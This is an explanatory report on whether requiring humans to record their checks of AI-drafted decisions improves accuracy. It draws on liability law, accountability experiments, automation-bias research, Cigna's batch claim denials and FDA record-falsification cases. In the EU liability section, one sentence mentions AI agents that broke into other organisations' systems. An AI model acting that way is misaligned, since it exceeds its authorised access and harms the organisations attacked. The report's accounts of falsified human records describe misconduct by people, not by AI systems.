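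Firms may also be unable to pay for the harm they cause. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 in assets whose pollution has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the firm can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $1,000 and it will take too little care. A small clinic might likewise be unable to pay for one permanent injury, though a large insurer could pay for 120 mistakes a month.

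Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that combining liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators know too little about risk and firms expect to escape some of the liability. This supports a modest legal minimum for checking, plus liability for harm, rather than regulating only results. A duty to keep records would belong in that minimum only if it made the checking easier to enforce.

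### What explanations and appeals add

Rights to an explanation and an appeal partly address the problem of silent victims, since people who know why they were refused can spot a mistake. In the example, checking complicated claims becomes worthwhile again once more than 12.5% of victims obtain compensation. An explanation that raised the share from 10% to 13% would be enough if the insurer had to pay the full $1,000 each time.

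Some businesses that oppose detailed rules on checking also oppose strong versions of these rights. Colorado's October draft would have let people obtain the final score or ranking that a system gave them. Crenshaw objected that this could expose proprietary models and help fraudsters work out how the models operate, and proposed disclosing only the categories of personal data behind the score. The concern is reasonable for software that detects fraud, but under this proposal the warehouse applicant would not learn how low their score was.

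The right to a human review can also be limited. Colorado's act requires a review only where it is commercially reasonable, and ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that companies may be able to limit appeals when they make too many decisions to review individually. The companies that automate the most decisions could then have the strongest grounds for not reviewing them.

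### How the threat of a lawsuit changes what firms write

Under strict liability, a claimant has to prove the harm and its cause but not that the firm was careless, so a record of how someone checked the output matters less. Under negligence, the court has to work out how careful the firm was. Shavell points out that courts cannot include in the standard of care anything they cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Without a record, a court is just as unlikely to know whether a reviewer read the physiotherapy letter. The insurer could spend money on things a court can see, such as training courses, and do less reading. People who oppose recorded checks are therefore more consistent if they accept strict liability.

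Firms may also record less if claimants can obtain the records. A note that the AI overlooked 18 physiotherapy letters this month helps a manager fix the software, but it also helps the next patient's lawyer show that the insurer knew about the problem. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's briefing on new European rules that expand disclosure, advises companies to review how they retain documents and to protect confidential legal analysis. It warns that many EU countries do not protect communications with in-house lawyers. A nervous company might respond by keeping fewer records, though the firm does not recommend this. A duty to record would make it unlawful to write nothing, but reviewers could still be vague.

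A legislature could reverse the incentive with a safe harbour, a rule that protects firms from liability if they documented their care, but this would encourage firms to comply only on paper. On a complicated claim, a one-minute note costing about 83 cents would remove $80 of the insurer's expected liability, and doing the $5 check would save it nothing more. Under a narrower version, the insurer would have to compensate the patient in every case, and an accurate record would reduce only an additional penalty.

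### Liability law in Europe

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, whether or not they were careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence, and if the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. This presumption apparently does not apply if the firm never created the evidence.

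The directive is much less useful against deployers. It covers manufacturers, importers and some others in the supply chain, but not an organisation that only uses a product. A deployer counts as a manufacturer if it develops software for its own use, presents someone else's software as its own by putting its name on it, or substantially modifies software outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. An insurer that built its own claims software would count as a manufacturer, but one that bought the same software and used it unchanged generally would not.

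Liability also depends on the type of harm. People can claim for death, physical or psychological injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an earlier print of the same law, states that purely financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French technology press, contrasts this with JPMorgan, a bank that leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses that person's money.

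A patient who paid for the refused scan would have lost only money and could not use the directive to recover it. If the delay made the spinal condition worse, the patient would have a recognised injury, but would still need a defective product and a defendant that the directive covers. The warehouse applicant could not use the directive. In any claim under the directive, the court would ask whether the software was defective, so a careful record of how someone checked its output would not be a defence in itself.

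Countries have also been slow to put the directive into national law. According to Reed Smith, with less than four months left before the deadline of 9 December 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and another 12 of the 27 member states had drafts.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who sue on the basis of fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and presumed that the fault had caused the harm unless the defendant showed otherwise, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. The Commission abandoned the proposal in February 2025, citing a lack of agreement, and the formal withdrawal followed on 6 October 2025, according to the European Economic and Social Committee's *Artificial intelligence liability directive* timeline. Baker McKenzie (2026) advises that fault-based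 claims generally fall under each country's own law.

Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the proposal in October 2026. The Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called its withdrawal "a big mistake", while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, said the AI Act already provided a full set of rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kokalari's argument is weak for deployers at present, because most of their duties under the Act do not apply until December 2027. But a new liability law might not help much either, because legislators may concentrate on developers. Recent incidents in which developers' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems prompted much of the debate. The Parliament came closer to the insurer example in 2020, when it called for strict liability for operators of high-risk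 AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page.

### Liability law in the United States

American deployers mostly face older laws on contracts, negligence and discrimination, but Colorado's new act changes how some of these laws apply to AI. In discrimination cases involving AI that the act covers, ZwillGen explains, courts will divide liability between the developer and the deployer by relative fault. The developer is not liable for uses that it did not intend, document, advertise or agree to, and neither company can use a contract to pass liability for its own discrimination to the other. This would give deployers a good reason to keep records, since in a dispute they might need to show that they followed the developer's instructions and checked for the problems they knew about.

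Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, and each person affected counts as a separate violation. If the warehouse company sent none of its 180 rejected applicants the required explanation, the maximum penalty would be $3.6 million, although the company would normally have 60 days to fix the problem first.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Mintz, describes Colorado's act as shifting attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes. But the act penalises procedural failures, so a company could comply even if half its original scores were wrong.

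## Does having to justify a check improve it?

People often think harder about a decision when they know they will have to explain it. In some experiments, though, having to explain has made no difference, and in others it has led people to defend a conclusion instead of testing it. The effect depends largely on whether people learn of the requirement before they decide, and on what they think the reader wants to hear.

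Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify a decision "accountability", and they distinguish two kinds. People under process accountability justify how they reached a decision, while people under outcome accountability answer for how it turned out. A duty to record checks on AI output mostly creates the first kind, and liability for wrong decisions creates the second.

### Answering for the method or the result

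People usually do better when they have to justify their method than when they answer for their results, according to most of the laboratory experiments comparing the two that are reviewed in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014). In one experiment, by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), people estimated probabilities about other people's attitudes. Those who expected to justify their method gave better-calibrated estimates than those who answered for accuracy, meaning that statements they called 70% likely turned out true closer to 70% of the time. A well-calibrated claims reviewer would know which decisions to have a colleague check.

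The usual explanation is that people who answer only for results feel pressure to succeed but get no guidance on how to do it. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared this to shouting at a baseball batter to get a hit. People who answer for their method can relax a little, knowing they will be safe if the method is defensible.

The advantage of having to answer for one's method depends on the task, as de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga found in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011). In three studies, people combined several pieces of information into one judgement. Those who answered for their method did better when the task was simple and each piece of information counted separately. The advantage disappeared when the meaning of one piece depended on the others. Checking whether a patient has had six weeks of physiotherapy is more like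 the simple tasks, but having to explain the steps may not help someone decide whether an unusual combination of symptoms justifies a scan, which is more like the complex ones.

Some researchers have found no benefit, as reported in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

### Ten months of forecasting

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so they are a poor guide to a duty that reviewers would work under for years. A forecasting tournament provided a much longer test. It was sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, an American government agency that funds research for the intelligence services. Over ten months in 2014 and 2015, 1,850 volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test. There were 137 questions, and volunteers could revise their answers until each question closed.

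The forecasters in the main comparison had 90 minutes of training. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups, judging one only on accuracy, another only on method, and the third equally on both. Half of the method score came from counts of activity, such as how many forecasts people made per question and how many links they put in their written reasons. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of how useful those reasons were.

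The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores zero, and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| | Judged on accuracy | Judged on both | Judged on method |
|---|---|---|---|
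| Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| How often a written reason led its reader to change a forecast | 8.2% | 9.9% | 10.6% |

The group judged on method was the least accurate. It trailed the group judged on accuracy by a small margin, 0.23 standard deviations, but the gap grew over the season. Among individual forecasters the difference was slight, and on a second measure of accuracy it was not statistically significant. Any accountability was probably better than none, since a group that was not held accountable scored 0.41, although the researchers warned that this group was not well matched with the others.

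Rewarding people for good method produced worse forecasts than rewarding them for accuracy. This is surprising, because the researchers had chosen which activities to reward by looking at what accurate forecasters did in earlier years, and in all three groups people who reported using the recommended methods more often were also more accurate. Perhaps good forecasters look for sources when a question calls for them, while people scored on links add them regardless. A regulator could make a similar mistake by requiring everyone to write long notes because careful reviewers do.

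Forecasters who had to justify their method did write more persuasive explanations. When readers changed a forecast in response to an explanation, they improved it 85% of the time, and the size of the improvement was about the same whichever group the writer belonged to. Readers therefore gained more overall from the groups that had to justify their method. This supports one argument for diligence records, that a reviewer's note about an overlooked physiotherapy letter can help colleagues who have not yet seen such a letter.

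The tournament is a better guide to some uses of AI than to others. Its forecasters could not look up whether North Korea would test a missile, whereas a claims reviewer can check how many weeks of physiotherapy a patient has had. The researchers thought process accountability might work best where standard practice reliably leads to the right answer. The forecasters also learned the result of each question, getting about three results a month on average, while a claims reviewer may never hear that a denial was wrong. An insurer that wanted to judge reviewers on results would first need a way to find out whether their decisions were right, such as planting known errors among the drafts.

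### Explaining a decision to someone whose view is unknown

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. According to Wilkins's (2019) summary in a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, they found that accountability usually helped most when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves and did not know what their audience thought.

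Both conditions make sense. The easiest way to justify a decision already made is to look for reasons in its favour. And someone who doesn't know what the reader wants can't simply supply it, so they have to prepare for objections of any kind. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) describes experiments by Tetlock in which people who knew their audience's view shifted their decisions towards it.

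A permanent duty to keep records would in principle meet the condition about timing, because reviewers would know from their first day that every claim needs a note. The condition about the audience is harder to meet, because the insurer's reviewers would soon learn whether their manager dislikes it when they overturn drafts. They would also see the AI's conclusion and reasons before forming their own view, so the easiest note to write would be one defending the draft.

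Colleagues who answer to different people can respond differently to the same duty to justify their decisions. *Do the Right Thing* simulated a meeting at an advertising agency, where the research staff's supervisors tend to favour numbers and the creative staff's favour empathy and personal judgement. Having to justify their answers can push managers towards the way of deciding that their own side prefers. At an insurer, a nurse who reports to the medical director might write about the patient's symptoms, while a claims handler who reports to the finance department might write about the wording of the policy.

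Patil and colleagues think this problem would prevent workplaces from matching many laboratory results. Experimenters usually hide what they consider a good method, so participants think broadly to protect themselves. But employers publish their procedures, so staff know exactly what is required and can follow a procedure even when it is inadequate.

The experimenters may also have unintentionally treated the two groups differently. Participants who answered for their method often expected an interview about their thinking, which might have made them feel that someone valued their views. Many of those who answered for results just got a bonus if they did well. Patil and colleagues suggest that even small changes in wording could matter, such as changing "we ask that you explain" to "you will be required to explain". A legal duty is closer to the second wording, though an employer could soften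 it by discussing the notes with the people who wrote them.

Tetlock told Beck, a journalist at *The Atlantic*, that accountability almost always changes how people decide, "but it's not always good". *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports experiments in which accountability generally did not help with politically charged tasks or those in which chance played a large part, and sometimes made people do worse. Hall (2015) cites studies that linked accountability to flawed performance reviews and more age stereotyping, so requiring written reasons may not be enough to make hiring fairer.

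### Accountability and automation bias

Researchers learned much of what they know about automation bias from flight simulators, decades before chatbots. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students watched gauges and a map while keeping a simulated aircraft on course. Half had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed attention. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

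The aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But the aid failed to report six events, and students using it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with only 0.18 for students without it. Researchers call these misses omission errors. On six other occasions, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six. These are commission errors, and only one student made none.

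The students followed the aid's mistakes even though they thought it less reliable than it was. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain the result. People can follow bad advice because they do not look at the other evidence, because they look at it and discount it, or because they look without taking it in. A log showing that a reviewer opened the physiotherapy letter would rule out only the first explanation.

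Some obvious remedies did little. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made the same mistakes as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The result for crews is a reason to doubt rules that rely on a second reviewer, although two people who check separately, as the EU's AI Act requires for some biometric matches, might do better than two who work together.

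Accountability looked more promising in an experiment that the same three researchers published in 2000. Wilkins reports that being accountable reduced both omission and commission errors among people monitoring an automated system. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time to try to identify targets in simulated combat. Those with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but the difference disappeared among students who knew they were accountable.

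The results were less encouraging when the participants were professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested trained pilots on airline-style cockpit automation and made some of them accountable for how they used it. This had no significant effect on performance. When the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable did better, whatever the experimenters had told them. That finding is weaker evidence, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and fly more carefully. The experimenters' instruction may have added little because pilots already answer for every flight. If so, a new duty might change the behaviour of a temporary claims reviewer more than that of an experienced doctor.

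Wilkins tested whether accountability works when nobody in authority is in the room, as will usually be the case for someone reviewing AI drafts. Forty people played a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Wilkins told half of them that they would be interviewed afterwards and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in both partners' separate scores, but not significantly in the combined score. Accountability therefore changed how people worked with the machine, but did not clearly make the pair more successful.

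### What auditors write

Auditors are the closest match to the people who would have to record their checks of AI output, because they already have to document their work in detail. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees*, asked auditors to assess a company's control environment, the management practices that are supposed to prevent fraud. The case came from a real client that had suffered a fraud. Each auditor justified their assessment in one of three kinds of memo: one that supported their conclusion, one that balanced the evidence, or one that listed important good and bad points for each component of the task.

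The auditors who wrote the component memo were the most confident that the company's controls would prevent fraud, even though that memo sounds the most rigorous. Agoglia and colleagues explain that most of the evidence about the company was positive, as it can be even at a company with a fraud, and that going through it component by component drew attention to more of the good points. The type of memo also affected the judgement of the senior auditors who reviewed the work.

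Something similar could happen with the scan claim. Suppose the form asks the reviewer to confirm the patient's identity, the dates of cover, the referral, the diagnosis code, the clinic's registration and the reason for denial. Five of the six answers are fine, so the page looks reassuring, even though the reviewer has spent most of the time on things that were never in doubt. The experiment shows that a more detailed form can produce a worse judgement. It does not show that the auditors would have judged better without a memo, because all of them wrote some kind of memo.

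Piercey (2006), in *Somewhat Possible or Substantial Doubt?*, found that auditors' risk assessments were more biased towards the conclusion they preferred when expressed in words than in numbers, yet easier to justify. An auditor who writes that a loss is "somewhat possible" can defend the phrase whether the chance is 5% or 40%. Piercey warned that documentation requirements could therefore have unintended effects when auditors express risk in words. A claims reviewer who writes "insufficient conservative treatment" has the same freedom, but loses most of it if the form has fields for the weeks of physiotherapy the patient completed and the weeks the policy requires.

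Majors reports in *Mitigating workpaper default effects that impair auditors risk assessment accuracy* that auditors are more likely to keep last year's risk rating when it already appears in the file, even if the risk has changed. As a result, they test too little where risk has risen and too much where it has fallen. An AI-written diligence record would likewise come prefilled for every claim, and a reviewer would probably be just as slow to change it.

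### Newer experiments with AI advice

Better information on the screen may not be enough, and recent studies of AI advice help to explain why. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people saw AI advice in displays that ranged from plain to rich. Richer displays made them agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

| | Plainest display | Richest display |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
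| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |

The paper's figures imply that the AI was right in about three in four trials. On that basis, people's overall accuracy rose from roughly 62% to 67%, because they gained more by following good advice than they lost by following bad advice. But they would have scored about 75% by always following the AI's advice. Across all the displays, they overruled correct advice about twice as often as wrong advice.

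For the insurer, whose AI is right 98% of the time, needless corrections could be an even bigger problem. If reviewers wrongly changed 2% of the 9,800 correct drafts, they would introduce 196 errors a month, nearly as many as the AI made. A duty that encouraged reviewers to look busy by disagreeing with the AI could do harm. Such harm is less likely when reviewers must cite a document that contradicts the draft, such as the physiotherapy letter.

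*Adjust for Trust* (2025) had more success with counter-explanations, which give people reasons to doubt the AI's recommendation. Showing these when users' trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23% and improved the accuracy of their final decisions by 8 to 20%. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting highly trusting users did worse than with no counter-explanations. The paper suggests that people stop examining a warning closely when it always appears.

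Both experiments changed what people saw, not whether they had to justify their decisions, so they do not show whether someone who must justify approving an AI's draft will catch more of its mistakes. But the result on constant warnings suggests that a form that asks the same question on every claim may work poorly. Each of the insurer's six reviewers would complete about 1,700 records a month. Wilkins notes that researchers do not know how long the effects of accountability last.

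### A better form for the scan claim

A busy manager would probably have reviewers fill in the form at the end of the job. A reviewer would read the AI's draft, click "deny", and then explain why. This order removes most of what made accountability work in the laboratory, because the reviewer is justifying a decision they have already made and that the AI suggested.

The insurer could instead show the reviewer the policy and the medical notes first. The reviewer would write "eight weeks completed, six required", and only then see the draft, which says there was no physiotherapy. The note would take no longer to write, but writing it would now be part of the check. But reading every file from scratch would use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. An insurer might reasonably use this order only for drafts that deny treatment, though the system would then have to hide the reason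 for the denial, and the reviewer would still know that the AI had proposed a denial.

Who reads the note also matters. If it goes only to a claims manager with a target for speed, reviewers will know what to write to satisfy the manager. A stock phrase would be less likely to satisfy a clinician from outside the department who could ask about any claim. Reviewers would not know which claims the clinician would choose or what they would object to, so they could prepare only by getting the decision right.

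The forecasting tournament suggests that reviewers should be judged on their results as well as their notes. Forecasters judged on both accuracy and method were about as accurate as those judged on accuracy alone, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as those of forecasters judged on method alone. If a law required only records, reviewers would be in the same position as the forecasters judged on method alone, unless employers also measured how many errors the reviewers caught.

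It is still uncertain whether writing a one-minute note would lead reviewers to catch enough extra errors to make up for the time it takes. In the insurer's case, they would have to catch about eight percentage points more. Accountability improved performance in some experiments, perhaps by that much, but the pilots, who were the most like experienced professional reviewers, did not improve significantly when the researchers made them accountable.

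## Do the records match what was done?

Writing a diligence record may make a reviewer more careful even if nobody else sees it, but a patient or inspector who relies on the record needs it to be true. Researchers rarely find out whether such records are true, because someone has to watch the work and then compare it with what the worker wrote. One group did this in hospital emergency departments. Elsewhere, most of the evidence comes from journalists and inspectors who caught particular companies with false records.

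### What emergency doctors wrote and what they did

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared the notes of nine licensed trainee doctors with what the doctors did in 180 consultations at two teaching hospitals. Observers in the room marked each step of the physical examination on a checklist, while two audio recorders captured the conversation. The researchers told the doctors that the study was about how they took histories and examined patients, and revealed only at the end that it was about the accuracy of their notes.

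An emergency doctor's note usually lists which parts of the body the doctor asked about for symptoms and which the doctor examined. The recordings confirmed only 38.5% of the entries about symptoms (755 of 1,961), and the observers confirmed 53.2% of the entries about examinations (760 of 1,429). The researchers counted an examination entry only if it implied something an observer could see, such as "Lungs clear to auscultation", which implies that the doctor used a stethoscope.

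Part of the gap came from a stock phrase. In 97 notes the doctor wrote that all other systems were negative, which the researchers took to mean that the doctor had covered all 14 systems on the standard list. The doctors had typically covered five in those consultations. Even without the stock phrase, the recordings confirmed only 54% of the entries about symptoms.

The table shows how many of the documented examinations the observers could not confirm. Most of these were of body parts that had little to do with the patient's complaint.

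| Patient's complaint | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen and genitourinary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears, nose or throat | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal or genitourinary symptoms | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

If we add up the cells where the examination matched the complaint, 7 of 101 entries (7%) were unconfirmed, compared with 75 of 155 (48%) in the other cells. The doctors' notes were therefore fairly reliable on the complaint that had brought the patient in, but very unreliable on the rest.

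An unconfirmed entry may still be true. Ten of the 12 observers were undergraduates, who may have missed things that only a doctor would notice, and the doctors may have gone back to patients when no observer was there. On the other hand, the researchers resolved doubtful cases in the doctors' favour, and people tend to work more carefully when someone is watching. Three of the original 12 doctors withdrew when they learned the study's real purpose. All nine who remained came from one training programme, so the percentages may not hold for other doctors, let alone for claims reviewers.

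The doctors had a reason to write long notes, because the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, has tied payment to documentation since 1995. Berdahl and colleagues suggest that insurers stop rewarding length. In *Meaningless Use*, Guilherme, Iyeke and colleagues (2023) similarly criticise a New York State initiative that asks emergency staff to record whether each admitted patient has a job and how they commute, arguing that busy staff will skip such questions or enter anything that completes the form.

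If claims reviewers behave like these doctors, the insurer can probably trust the entry about physiotherapy when a denial depends on physiotherapy. It should be much more doubtful about the boxes for the patient's identity and the clinic's registration. But AI also makes mistakes on points that are not in dispute. If the software has mixed up two patients with the same name, the identity check matters most, and the reviewer may have ticked that box without looking. A form with two or three questions would produce fewer false entries than one with ten, but it would leave more of the draft unchecked.

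### The signatures on Cigna's denials

A signature gives an outsider even less to check than a doctor's note does. In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The insurer Cigna refused to pay on the grounds that the test was not "medically necessary", and one of its medical directors signed the letter. In 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the same director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

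Cigna's PXDX software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. If they did not match, the software sent the claim to a medical director to deny. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 30,000 hours at the invented insurer's rate of six minutes a claim.

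Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed the list, said it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse and that reviewing each one by hand would be an "administrative hassle". His argument defends the list but not the doctor's signature. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and the signature implied that one had.

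When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. An independent reviewer then overruled Cigna, seven months after the test. One case cannot show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Appeals would not have shown it either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

Van Terheyden suspected that the director had not taken much care, but could not have proved it from the letter. The proof was in a spreadsheet that Cigna sent its medical directors every month, showing how many cases each had cleared. It listed 121,000 denials in two months for the director who had signed van Terheyden's letter. At six minutes each, those would have taken one person about six years of full-time work, so it was clear without reading any files that the director could not have reviewed them properly. Cigna had the figures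 all along, but apparently used them to track how fast its doctors worked.

Two members of Cigna health plans sued the company in federal court in California. They allege that it broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. Their complaint relies on the 1.2-second average, which they could not have learned from their own denial letters. Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding.

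Timing data is good at detecting reviewers who spend a second on each claim, but much less good at detecting those who spend four minutes on a claim that needs ten. A later ProPublica article, which the campaign group PNHP republished, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that gave a handling time of four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Day, a doctor who worked for Cigna, recalled that medical directors sent messages saying they could not do the cases well in that time. A review rushed in this way would look normal in the log. If a regulator set a minimum time, reviewers could meet it by leaving the file open while they did something else.

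### What drug makers must do to keep records honest

Drug manufacturers have worked under much stricter rules on records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can treat a drug as adulterated because the factory's controls were inadequate, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the drug itself. Patients and pharmacists cannot see how a factory tested a batch, so they rely on inspectors, who depend heavily on the factory's paperwork.

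The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) says that records should be attributable to a particular person, legible, contemporaneous (written during the work), original or a true copy, and accurate. The industry shortens this to ALCOA. The guidance is not binding, but it interprets regulations that are. An insurer could adapt most of its recommendations.

| What the FDA expects of drug makers | What the insurer could do |
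|---|---|
| Staff record data as they produce it, and never on scraps of paper to copy out later | Reviewers write the note while the file is open, not at the end of the day |
| Staff who change or approve records do not share logins | Each reviewer signs in separately |
| Software keeps an audit trail, a time-stamped history of every change and deletion, and whoever reviews the record also reviews its history | If someone changes "eight weeks" to "none", a supervisor can see both versions |
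| The people who write the records do not control the system's settings | Claims managers cannot edit or delete reviewers' notes |
| The firm controls blank forms and keeps spoiled ones, with a reason for replacing them | A reviewer cannot discard an awkward note and start again |
| The firm investigates any suspected falsification formally | A manager cannot settle the matter with a quiet word |

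Even with these rules, inspectors keep finding false records. Alston & Bird (2018), a law firm, noted that the FDA had been sending more warning letters about unreliable data since 2014. Some were about batch records that people had signed without reviewing, and others about steps that staff had recorded but never performed.

The FDA was still finding the same problems in 2026. *Tentamus India Private Limited* (2026), a warning letter to a testing laboratory in Hyderabad, describes five blank maintenance forms that someone had already signed and dated as the person who did the work. On the first day of the inspection, the investigator saw the laboratory manager sign records and backdate them by five months. The investigator also found two rubbish bags full of torn test records, which staff had tried to remove as the inspection began. Previous inspections had criticised the laboratory for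 not recording its work at the time.

A microbiologist at a Mexican manufacturer of over-the-counter drugs recorded that routine samples had been collected, but admitted when investigators asked that nobody had taken them, according to the FDA's *Laboratorios Jaloma S.A. de C.V* (2026). The company responded by training its staff, planning internal audits and adding boxes to its logbooks for incubation start and end times. The FDA called this inadequate, partly because the company had not checked which of its older results were valid. The extra boxes were unlikely to help much on their own, because a person who will invent a sample can also invent a start time.

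Warning letters describe the factories with the worst problems, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of the industry's records are false. They are more useful as evidence of how false records are discovered. At another Indian firm, investigators waited several days for an equipment logbook and received one that looked new. They later found the original in the document room, and the two did not match, as RAPS reports in *FDA warns firm in India for falsified logbooks*. At a company called Apollo, data from the production machines exposed false entries that workers had made in batch records, according to Citeline's *Human-Machine Interface Ratted On Apollo Workers Who Fibbed Batch Data*.

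In each case the investigators compared the record with something else, such as a machine's data, another logbook or the answer to a direct question. The microbiologist's false entry about the samples could have been signed, legible and written on the right day. Record-keeping rules make an entry harder to alter later, but they do little to stop someone from writing a false one. An insurer that adopted all of ALCOA would still need to compare some of its reviewers' notes with the claim files.

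### The record that nobody made at Boeing

A missing record can do more damage than a false one if other people rely on that record to know they have work to do. On 5 January 2024 a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 about 14,800 feet above Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some versions of the aircraft have an emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

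*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, found that Boeing delivered an aircraft without the four bolts that should have stopped its door plug from sliding upwards. Factory workers had removed the bolts and opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets. Boeing's procedure required workers to create a removal record whenever they disturbed a part that had already passed inspection. Nobody created the record, which would have listed the tasks and quality sign-offs needed to put the part back. Someone later closed the plug without the bolts, and no inspector looked at it. Over the following flights, the plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch until it came free.

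One form would probably have led an inspector to the missing bolts, which supports a duty to keep records, but Boeing's workers already had that duty. For at least ten years, the company had had trouble getting people to follow the procedure. The NTSB found the instructions unclear and hard to use, and the training in how to create removal records insufficient. Nobody on duty when the plug was opened or closed had experience of the job. In *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, the NTSB also blamed the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates Boeing, for failing to make sure that the company dealt with "repetitive and systemic" problems in removing parts.

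The accident is better evidence for making the next step in the work depend on a record than for simply ordering people to write one. Boeing's system could not prompt anyone for a removal record because it had no way to detect that someone had opened the plug. The insurer's software produces the drafts itself, so it could block each denial letter until the reviewer had completed the note. This would prevent reviewers from forgetting the note, though a reviewer in a hurry might then write a false one.

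This would not work for AI that staff use outside the official system. If a claims handler pastes a patient's notes into a public chatbot and copies the answer into a letter, the insurer's software will treat the letter as written by a person. It will not prompt the handler for a diligence record, and an inspector who samples the records will never come across the claim. A deployer could therefore have complete and truthful records and still know nothing about its riskiest use of AI.

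### When AI writes the paperwork

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs, told FDA inspectors in October 2025 that it had used AI agents to create its product specifications, procedures and master production records. These documents tell staff how to make each product and what to record. In its warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA said that nobody had reviewed them properly. Purolea had also sold its products without first showing, as the law requires, that its manufacturing process worked reliably. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known about the requirement because the AI agent never mentioned it.

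The inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. AI did not cause all of this, but it let a firm that lacked basic knowledge of the rules produce the kind of documents they require. Before AI tools existed, such a company would have had to hire someone who knew the rules, copy another firm's documents or go without them. If it had gone without, an inspector could at least have seen from the missing documents that something was wrong.

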